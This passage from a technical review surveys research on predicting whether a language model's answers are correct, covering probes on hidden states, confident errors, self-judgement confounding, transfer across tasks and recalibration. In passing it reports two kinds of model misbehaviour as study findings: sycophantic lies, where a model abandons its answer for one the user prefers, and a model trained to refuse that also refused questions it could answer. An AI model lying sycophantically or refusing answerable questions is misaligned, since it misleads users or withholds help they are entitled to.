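If difficulty is mostly shared across models, one model's successes and failures should help predict another's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on the combined MMLU records of eight models. This generalized correctness model reads the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote it. For comparison, they also trained eight copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a single model's record.

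The generalized model had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.825 for the separate copies, and it was better for all eight models. For Qwen3-8B itself, one of the eight, training on only its own record gave an AUROC of 0.835, and adding the other seven records raised this to 0.867.

The generalized model had eight times as many examples as each copy, but longer training did not close the gap. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the generalized model still scored higher on Llama3.1-8B's answers, by 0.912 to 0.894. It also scored 0.876 on answers by Phi-3-mini, a model it was not trained on, while a copy trained on Phi-3-mini's own record scored 0.853.

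When the predictor was given only the question and the chosen option, removing the model's name from its training prompts lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. The answer made a larger difference. For Llama3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.781 with the question alone to 0.852 with the chosen option and 0.890 with the full response. If a predictor can identify the correct answer, it can judge the chosen option without any information about the model that chose it.

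These results show that a predictor can do well using shared information, but they don't rule out that a model also has useful privileged knowledge. Except when Qwen3-8B predicted itself, no predictor in this comparison had access to the activations of the model it was judging.

Models share a pattern of errors on multiple-choice questions, and *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces the largest part of it to a preference for certain answer letters rather than to gaps in knowledge. A predictor that sees the chosen letter could exploit this preference. Still, agreement between two large models in the same study flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 samples from Qwen itself did, although the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

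A model's uncertainty also reflects a problem's difficulty when its answer is right. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) looks only at mathematics problems that a given model solved. The model's answers to these problems were less stable under small perturbations when the problems were harder for other models. An estimator that uses this instability would partly measure how difficult a problem is for models in general.

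### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that the usual comparisons hide privileged knowledge because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 800 of them. A predictor that copies the second model's results to predict the first's is right on those 800 questions, and its AUROC over all 1,000 is 0.8. It is wrong on all 200 questions where the models differ, so its AUROC on those is 0. A probe on the second model's activations could therefore predict the first model's results well by detecting whether the second model will succeed.

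Restricting the test to disputed questions also removes the effect of shared difficulty, at least in a simple model. Let $d$ be a question's difficulty and $a_T$ and $a_S$ the abilities of the target model and the outside source. Suppose each model succeeds with odds $e^{a_T-d}$ and $e^{a_S-d}$, independently once the difficulty is fixed. With $p_T$ and $p_S$ as the matching probabilities,

$$\frac{P(\text{only target right})}{P(\text{only source right})} = \frac{p_T(1-p_S)}{p_S(1-p_T)} = \frac{e^{a_T-d}}{e^{a_S-d}} = e^{a_T-a_S}.$$

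The difficulty cancels. On disputed questions, a predictor that knows only how hard each question is would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Ashuach and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. They trained linear probes on the last token of every question, at every fifth layer and the final layer, but scored the probes only on the disputed questions.

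On the full factual sets, a probe on the target's own activations did not consistently outperform the best outside probe. On the disputed questions, it did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the differences were statistically significant. Its advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew towards the later ones. This is encouraging for heads on the final hidden state, since information specific to the model does not seem to fade before that point.

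### How large the private signal is

Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage on factual questions at about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the model's own probe closes:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{outside}}}.$$

Their appendix gives both the share and the difference in AUROC, averaged over layers, which is enough to estimate each probe's score. For Gemma on disputed TriviaQA questions, the difference is 0.034 and the share is 6.8%. Dividing the difference by the share gives a score of about 0.50 for the outside probe, and adding the difference gives about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe. The table shows more examples, calculated the same way and therefore approximate.

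| Target and dataset | All questions, own | All questions, outside | Disputed, own | Disputed, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, HotpotQA | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

On disputed questions, both probes perform close to chance. Across the nine combinations, the own probe scored between about 0.50 and 0.57, and between 0.53 and 0.59 at the best layer. The model's activations may contain some private information about its success, but these probes extract very little of it.

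#### A better probe or a misled opponent?

The lead could also arise because the outside probe does badly on disputed questions. During training, that probe learns to use signs that its own source model will succeed, since these usually mean the target will succeed too. On a disputed question, by definition, one model succeeds and the other fails, so the same signs predict the wrong result for the target. The target's own probe could then score higher without containing any private information about the target.

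Ashuach and colleagues added Qwen3-32B in the appendix. On disputed TriviaQA questions, the model's own probe had a statistically significant lead of 0.022 over the outside probe, but the two scored only about 0.49 and 0.46. The model's own probe was no better than chance, and it led because the outside probe was worse.

The misled-probe explanation still requires some model to have private information, because the outside probe can be misled only if the source's activations contain signs of the source's own success. Ashuach and colleagues found that the target's own probe outperformed the outside probe for every pair of models, whichever was the target. If neither model in a pair had private information, the probe on the model with the richer representation of the question should predict better for both targets. Each pair must therefore include a model with private information, so at most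 one of the three models could lack it. The lead is reasonable evidence that privileged knowledge exists, but a poor measure of how much a given target has.

The absolute scores don't show how much of the lead comes from each cause. Outside probes averaged about 0.52 on the disputed factual questions, so they were not misled on balance. But they were trained on the target's record and could have learned which topics it is good at, which would raise their scores and could hide the effect of misleading signs.

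In the appendix, Ashuach and colleagues respond to a different objection, that disputed questions are harder and unusual in ways that favour the own probe. They argue that such a shift should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outside probes dropped substantially and the own probes kept an advantage. However, the drops were similar. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the own probe dropped by about 0.22 and the outside probe by about 0.23. The outside probe would also drop slightly more if its source were misleading, and their argument does not address that possibility.

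A fairer comparison would be with a probe on a third model whose results were not used to select the disputed questions, because the probe's errors would not be built into the test.

### Facts, mathematics and finished answers

In mathematics, Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage for a model's own activations, even on disputed problems. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, outside probes mostly did better. The GSM1K comparison used only 142 to 216 disputed problems per pair, but MATH, with at least 2,500 per pair, also showed no advantage.

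The difference between facts and mathematics is plausible. Whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on what was in its training data and what it retained, which another model can't infer from the question. The difficulty of a calculation depends more on its structure, which any capable reader can see.

Ashuach and colleagues also tested what the probes respond to by reducing each question to its names and nouns, as in "This text discusses...", and giving this list to the target model. Probes on the resulting activations kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance AUROC on factual questions and 76% on MATH, but fell to chance on GSM1K. For factual questions, much of the signal therefore comes from which people, places and things are mentioned. The probes could be detecting how obscure these are in general or how familiar the model is with them, and the experiment does not separate the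 two.

In Kirin's comparison of responses to the same puzzle, text classifiers matched the probe, but the comparison covered only the start of the reasoning. Kirin also tested hidden states near the end of the reasoning. Adding them to token probabilities, response length and simple measures of puzzle difficulty raised AUROC by 0.106 on 680 logic puzzles. On 599 new puzzles, the gain was 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098.

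Classifiers can also do well at locating errors in an answer when they use activations from a model that didn't write it. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to mark the first token of each false passage. Some classifiers used activations from the model that wrote the text, and others used activations from a different model reading it. The second group could match or beat the first, even when the reading model was smaller than the writing model. The writing models had 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

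The same pattern appears when models predict their behaviour rather than their correctness. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how each model's answers would change if the prompt changed. A model did as well when trained on the other's behaviour as when trained on its own.

But outside predictors often need more computation. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their definition concerns what a model reports about itself, but computation also matters when evaluating a self-evaluation head. The model has already computed the hidden state the head reads, while an outside 8-billion-parameter model has to process the whole text again. An outside predictor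 that needs about as little computation as the head would be something like Seo and colleagues' small encoder, which a probe on Llama beat on every test set in the comparison above.

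## Does the estimate follow truth, recall or the model's own verdict?

An estimator trained on answers labelled right or wrong can learn to detect anything that usually accompanies a right answer. A model that answers correctly has usually recalled something about the subject, and would usually judge its answer correct if asked. An estimator that detected only recall, or only the model's own judgement, would therefore score well on ordinary test data.

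Confident errors are the hard case because the answer is false even though the model recalls and endorses it. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) show in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that a model can be wrong with high certainty even when it has the correct knowledge. An estimator that follows truth should give such an answer a low probability, while one that follows recall or the model's own verdict would give it a high one.

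### Recognising the subject

Before a model can recall a fact about a person or a film, it has to recognise the name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this step. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature is active on only some inputs, so researchers can often tell what it responds to.

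Gemma 2 models answered questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan".

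These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost every question, including one about a famous player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, and that attention normally carries facts about the subject to the last token. The effects were weaker in the two larger models the researchers tested.

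This is good evidence for an internal recall signal that the model uses. But recognising a name doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a model can have learned many facts about Barack Obama and still give the wrong birthplace. A different feature, which responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, predicted Gemma 2B's errors before it answered, with an AUROC of 0.732.

### Errors built on real associations

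If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, it is wrong, but it is using a real association, because the two names often appear together. If it says that an obscure person was born in Portland, it may have no such association to use. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call these associated and unassociated hallucinations. They separated the two kinds in three steps:

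1. The model completes 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, and a grader compares each answer with Wikidata, a public database of facts.
2. The researchers block attention to the person's name and measure how much the model's output probabilities change.
3. They average this change over the correct answers. A wrong answer with a larger change than this average counts as associated, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

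Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, and about 29% of errors about the people with the most Wikipedia page views.

Cheang and colleagues then disrupted the computation at the name, at the last token and in the attention between them, across different layers. Correct answers and associated errors depended on much the same parts of the network, while unassociated errors depended on them less. The attention result was expected because the errors had been sorted by attention, but the other two interventions provide separate evidence. By layer 25, the last-token hidden states of associated errors overlapped heavily with those of correct answers, while those of unassociated errors formed a separate cluster.

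The table shows how well different estimates separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B, measured by AUROC.

| Estimate | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
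| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The final hidden state gave the best result for both kinds of error, but its AUROC was 0.24 lower for associated errors than for unassociated ones. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.92 to 0.63. Page views alone detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, which suggests that these errors are easy to detect in large part because the person is obscure.

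Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. "Mainly" is fair, but an AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance, so hidden states don't reflect recall alone. The sorting rule also exaggerates the contrast, because it counts an error as associated only if the answer depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Many errors that involve some recall therefore end up in the unassociated group.

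The overlap also made it harder to teach the model to refuse. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had produced such errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on questions that had produced them to only 33%.

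### When the model's verdict is wrong

The estimate may follow recall or the model's own verdict on its answer instead of truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tests the second possibility, which requires answers that the model misjudges.

Lu had four models answer mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a given film character. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. For one answer of each kind, the model then had to say whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model gave at least 70% probability to "Yes" or to "No" in both cases. This produces four groups:

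| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

In the conflict cases, B and C, an estimator that follows truth should rank B above C, and one that follows the model's verdict should do the reverse.

The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the model sees the request for a verdict. Lu averages them within each group and computes two directions:

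$$w_{\text{verdict}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)\big], \qquad w_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)\big].$$

The first compares endorsed answers with rejected ones while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares correct answers with wrong ones while holding the verdict fixed. Their sum is $\mu_A-\mu_D$, so a probe trained only on cases where correctness and verdict agree would mix the two.

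Lu then fitted both directions on one subject and tested them on the conflict cases of the other. The table gives the first direction's AUROCs for predicting the verdict and the second direction's AUROCs for predicting correctness.

| Model | Verdict, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Verdict, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
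| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The verdict direction scored above chance in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, at 0.167 to 0.441. It was therefore following the verdict, because correctness and verdict are exact opposites on conflict cases. An AUROC of 0.222 for correctness, for example, is the same as 0.778 for the verdict.

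The change of subject doesn't fully explain this failure. When Lu fitted and tested the directions on different questions from the same subject, the correctness direction was still below chance in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.693.

Lu also fitted a difference-of-averages direction from the correctness labels alone. In all eight cross-subject tests, it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. This result matters more in practice because ordinary probes learn from the same kind of labels. Such a direction can pick up the model's verdict because models endorse correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the mathematics data, for example, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 93% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones.

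#### What a score below chance means

An AUROC below 0.5 on conflict cases doesn't mean that the direction ranks correct answers below wrong ones in general. Lu also measured how correctness and verdict each affect its score across all four groups, comparing answers to the same question. For Llama's correctness direction, fitted on mathematics and tested on films, the estimated effects are

$$\text{score} = 0.211\,o + 0.554\,s - 0.085\,os,$$

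where $o$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $s$ is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. The four groups then score as follows:

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| A: correct and endorsed | 0.68 |
| C: wrong but endorsed | 0.43 |
| B: correct but rejected | −0.26 |
| D: wrong and rejected | −0.85 |

Correct answers score higher than wrong ones, both among the answers the model endorses and among those it rejects, so the direction contains information about correctness. But the verdict has a larger effect, so wrong answers the model endorses score higher than correct answers it rejects. Lu found positive effects of both correctness and verdict in all eight tests, and the verdict's effect was always larger.

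Even the positive effect of correctness may not be a separate truth signal. Lu treats the verdict as yes or no, but a yes verdict could be stronger for correct answers than for wrong ones. The difference between A and C would then partly reflect the strength of the verdict. The main pattern held at several confidence thresholds, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

#### How far the result extends

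The pattern held after controlling for answer length, token probabilities and differences between questions. It also appeared on MMLU and TruthfulQA. In all 16 tests on these two benchmarks, the verdict direction was above chance and the correctness direction was below it.

But the test includes only problems that passed its filters, 362 of 5,549 in mathematics for OLMo-3-7B. The filters require at least one correct answer, which excludes every question the model got wrong all eight times and so leaves out its most persistent errors. The sample therefore doesn't show how often the model's verdict is wrong in ordinary use.

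The models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the directions are simple differences between averages. A non-linear probe, or one trained specifically on conflict cases, might follow correctness better. The main AUROCs are also averages over layers 40% to 80% of the way through the network, so they don't directly describe a head on the final hidden state, but Lu reports that the verdict direction outperformed the correctness direction in 91% of cross-subject comparisons across all layers.

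The finding is consistent with the result in Gemma, where a confidence signal that forms just after the answer predicted almost perfectly whether the model would approve that answer. Neither result shows why the model approves an answer. It may have checked the answer, the answer may be familiar, or the model may generally tend to approve its own answers.

### Uncertainty and error as separate features

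Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate the signals for uncertainty and correctness with sparse autoencoders. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities for the four answer letters. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain.

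The researchers compared each feature's activity on uncertain and confident answers that were correct, and on wrong and right answers that were confident. In Llama, 700 features were more active only when the model was uncertain and 255 only when it was wrong. Another 102, which the researchers call confounded, were more active in both cases.

Among the features, the confounded ones, which tracked both error and uncertainty, predicted correctness best. Three of them, at layer 18, gave an AUROC of 0.787, while features that tracked only error stayed near chance. Output entropy did slightly better, at 0.805.

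Patel and colleagues also removed features to see what they do. Removing one uncertainty feature from the last layer lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Removing features linked only to error changed accuracy by only 0.03 points on average. When they removed 55 confounded features together, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.0% and average entropy fell from 0.824 to 0.205.

The paper describes the confounded features as harmful to the output, but removing them probably makes the model badly overconfident. Removing them lowered entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. If the three less likely letters are equally likely, the probability on the top letter rose from about 76% to about 96%, while accuracy rose by only one point.

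The evidence for a separate group of error features is weaker. Only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that group when the researchers split confident from uncertain answers at the median, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be in the group by chance. It is clearer that features tied to error but not to uncertainty had little predictive value on these multiple-choice questions.

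### Errors that repeat

A model can also show confidence in a wrong answer by repeating it every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the greedy answer. In Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with size.

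They then compared how well different methods detect the two kinds. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained probe on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.91 |

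Semantic entropy is bound to fail here because it measures only disagreement, so the other rows are more informative. The trained probe lost about 0.10 but remained far above chance, so the hidden states, or at least the questions they represent, still help identify these errors. Tan and colleagues chose the probe's layer on validation data, so this result doesn't isolate the final layer.

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) address the circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers per question and separated repeated errors, where most of the samples agreed on the wrong answer, from other errors. They then trained a detector on two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector saw only how a single answer formed, not the other samples, yet it was still worse at detecting repeated errors. The difference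 was 0.09 to 0.12 AUROC for one model, and smaller or less certain on two of three datasets for the other. The detector still achieved AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors.

Under this looser definition, repeated errors made up 59–77% of wrongly answered questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 62–67% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 16–30% for one of the diffusion models. Whether an error repeats therefore depends on the model as well as the question.

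### Why probes still catch many wrong answers

Trained probes have often scored above 0.8 on models' own answers, which may seem hard to square with their difficulties on confident errors. Part of the explanation is the mix of errors in the test data. Imagine an estimator that detects recall perfectly but has no information about truth. It gives one high score to all correct answers and associated errors and one low score to all unassociated errors. With Cheang and colleagues' counts for Llama, its AUROC would be

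$$\frac{7381 + 0.5 \times 1406}{7381 + 1406} \approx 0.92.$$

A correct answer scores higher than every unassociated error and the same as every associated one. For the most popular people, where associated errors are more common, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.85. An estimate can therefore have a high overall AUROC and still fail completely on errors that come from strong but misleading associations.

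Binary labels contribute to this problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may have support for a statement, for its opposite, or for neither. They tested 16 open models on true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The statements about invented things produced their own signal, and truth and falsehood were not simply opposite ends of one direction. A self-evaluation head trained on right and wrong answers has to put answers with no support in the same class as answers with misleading support. If answers with no support are more common, the head can learn mostly to detect missing knowledge.

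But confident errors still differ from correct answers. The final hidden state separated associated errors from correct answers better than chance, and Lu's scores were higher for correct answers when the model's verdict was held fixed. Training on the hard cases also seems to help, since Tan and colleagues' probe reached 0.81 after training on self-consistent errors.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, similarly studied cases where the model knew the answer. They checked that a model consistently answered a question correctly, then looked for harmless changes to the prompt that made it answer wrongly. Adjusting the activations corrected up to 22% of these errors but less than 8% of those where the model seemed to lack the fact, which supports distinguishing the two kinds of error. High-certainty errors despite knowledge occurred at rates of 9% to 43%. Probes trained to detect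 them outperformed general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

A second model can help more, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer, and combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. Average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86.

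A second model can help even if it is smaller. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors in SciQ, a probe on Qwen's own states scored 0.825 and a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama's states scored 0.813, but combining them raised the score to 0.845. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the combination scored 0.879, though the Llama probe alone scored 0.874. For these errors, the larger Llama's knowledge of the subject was more useful than any privileged knowledge in Qwen's activations, but using it required running a model ten times the size.

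## Moving to new subjects and setting a threshold

A system that acts on a confidence estimate needs a threshold. For example, it might withhold every answer rated below 0.8. Developers choose the threshold using one set of questions, but users ask different ones. On the new questions, the estimator may no longer rank right answers above wrong ones. It may still rank them well but give probabilities that are too high or too low. The model may also get a different share of the questions right, which changes how likely an answer with a given score is to be right.

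Bayes' rule shows how these failures differ. Let $\pi$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ be how often the score $s$ occurs among correct and incorrect answers. The odds that an answer with score $s$ is correct are

$$\frac{P(c=1\mid s)}{P(c=0\mid s)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)} .$$

If $f_1$ and $f_0$ overlap more on the new subject, AUROC falls. If both shift together, AUROC stays the same, but a score of 0.8 no longer corresponds to the same probability. If only $\pi$ changes, the odds at every score change by the same factor.

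That factor can be large. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B answered 70.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but 22.4% of those in PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Suppose an estimator is calibrated on TriviaQA and its scores for right and wrong answers have the same distributions on PopQA. An estimate of 0.8, or odds of 4, should then become odds of $4 \times 0.289/2.42 \approx 0.48$ on PopQA, or a probability of 0.32.

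### Directions that differ between tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking with a self-evaluation head that applies logistic regression to the final hidden state at the token that ends the answer. They trained a separate head on Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to each of seven datasets. These cover general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ) and mathematics problems (SVAMP and GSM8K).

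Heads trained on one of the three general factual sets worked on the other two. Most other transfers lost a lot of AUROC, and the biomedical and mathematics sets were the most isolated. The results were similar for two other models and for a layer three quarters of the way up, so reading an earlier layer did not solve the problem.

The researchers also measured the cosine between the heads' weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, but the heads for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had one above 0.7. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values for science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA. In five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

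"Orthogonal" overstates the first result. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The cosine also explained only about a third of the variation in the heads' AUROC loss on a new task. These losses are therefore better evidence of poor transfer than the angles are.

Training on more tasks did not fix the problem when the target task was missing. When Azizian and colleagues trained a head on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, performance again dropped substantially. A larger network with 16 specialised parts did no better than the linear head. But one linear head trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven separate heads. One direction can therefore work for many tasks if the training data includes labels from each.

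Kadavath and colleagues had more success with a new task. Training on four other tasks improved their P(IK) head's performance on GSM8K, but they fine-tuned the whole model, so its hidden states could change along with the head.

### Shared directions that one task does not reveal

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain uses a mixture of them, because nothing in its training data distinguishes the general ones from the rest. This would explain why one direction can work in every domain while separately trained probes don't transfer.

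The experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. These probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its original answer for one the user prefers. Training on all domains together restored good performance.

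To isolate the general directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions were accurate in every domain. They then removed four of these and trained probes on single domains. These probes were still accurate in their own domain, but their accuracy fell towards chance in the others. The same model therefore has both general and domain-specific directions.

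They also found a much better predictor of transfer than the ordinary cosine. For two probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and it can differ greatly from the cosine of their weights. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the probes have weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. Their cosine is −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83, because the coordinate on which they disagree barely varies.

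This correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because if probe B works well in a domain, any probe whose scores closely follow B's should work well there too. Computing the correlation also requires a good probe for the new domain, so it can't replace labelled data from that domain.

These experiments concern true statements and lies, whereas a self-evaluation head predicts whether the model's own answer is correct. A signal about the model's own answers can also transfer to new subjects without tracking truth. In Lu's conflict test, the direction for the model's verdict transferred between mathematics and films, but the direction for correctness mostly followed the verdict.

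Post-training can make transfer worse. Probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A head that transfers well on a base model therefore needs retesting after post-training.

### Changes of wording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of true and false statements from four datasets while keeping their subjects the same. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged their word order to resemble Yoda's speech, or translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

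For each altered dataset, they measured how unexpected the text was to the model, using perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token), and how well probes separated true statements from false ones, using AUROC. They then fitted a line to AUROC against perplexity. A more negative slope means that the probes get worse faster as the wording becomes less familiar to the model.

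On simple statements, two kinds of probe and P(True) all started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B. The standardised slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe and −0.64 for P(True). P(True), the output-layer estimate, was therefore the most sensitive to wording here, although the probes had the advantage of being trained. Across models, the non-linear probe's slope ranged from −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so larger models were not generally more robust.

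Translation lowered AUROC more than its effect on perplexity would suggest. On MMLU, AUROC fell about as steeply for questions the model could answer correctly as for the full set, so familiarity with a subject did not prevent the decline.

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered version, so they tested whether the activations still separated true from false, rather than whether an existing probe would keep working. A fixed probe can fail even when the information is still there. With negated statements, for example, retrained non-linear probes did as well as they did on the originals. But Azizian and colleagues note in their review that when Levinstein and Herrmann applied existing probes to negated statements, accuracy fell by roughly 20%.

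Some loss of confidence on garbled text may be appropriate for a self-evaluation head. If typos make the model answer a question wrongly, the estimated chance of success should fall. Haller and colleagues tested statements supplied to the model rather than its own answers, so their results can't separate this justified drop from a failure of the estimator.

### Recalibration

Sometimes the ranking carries over and only the probabilities are wrong. Xiao, Patil and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on MMLU records, then applied this generalized correctness model to TriviaQA answers.

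| Predictor | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Generalized model, trained on MMLU | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| Generalized model after recalibration | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The recalibration used 5% of the new dataset, or about 700 graded answers. The generalized model ranked the answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, so a new mapping from scores to probabilities was enough.

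Untrained estimates can have the same problem. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues' Internal Confidence had similar AUROCs on TriviaQA and GSM8K, but its ECE was 0.254 on TriviaQA and 0.031 on GSM8K.

There are several ways to fit a new mapping. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the original estimate. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling compute

$$p_{\text{temp}} = \sigma(z/T), \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(az+b).$$

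Platt scaling can move an estimate across 0.5 because it adds an offset, $b$, whereas temperature scaling fits only $T$ and cannot. If only the share of correct answers changes, an offset is exactly the correction needed. For the move from TriviaQA to PopQA, it would be $\log(0.289/2.42) \approx -2.1$.

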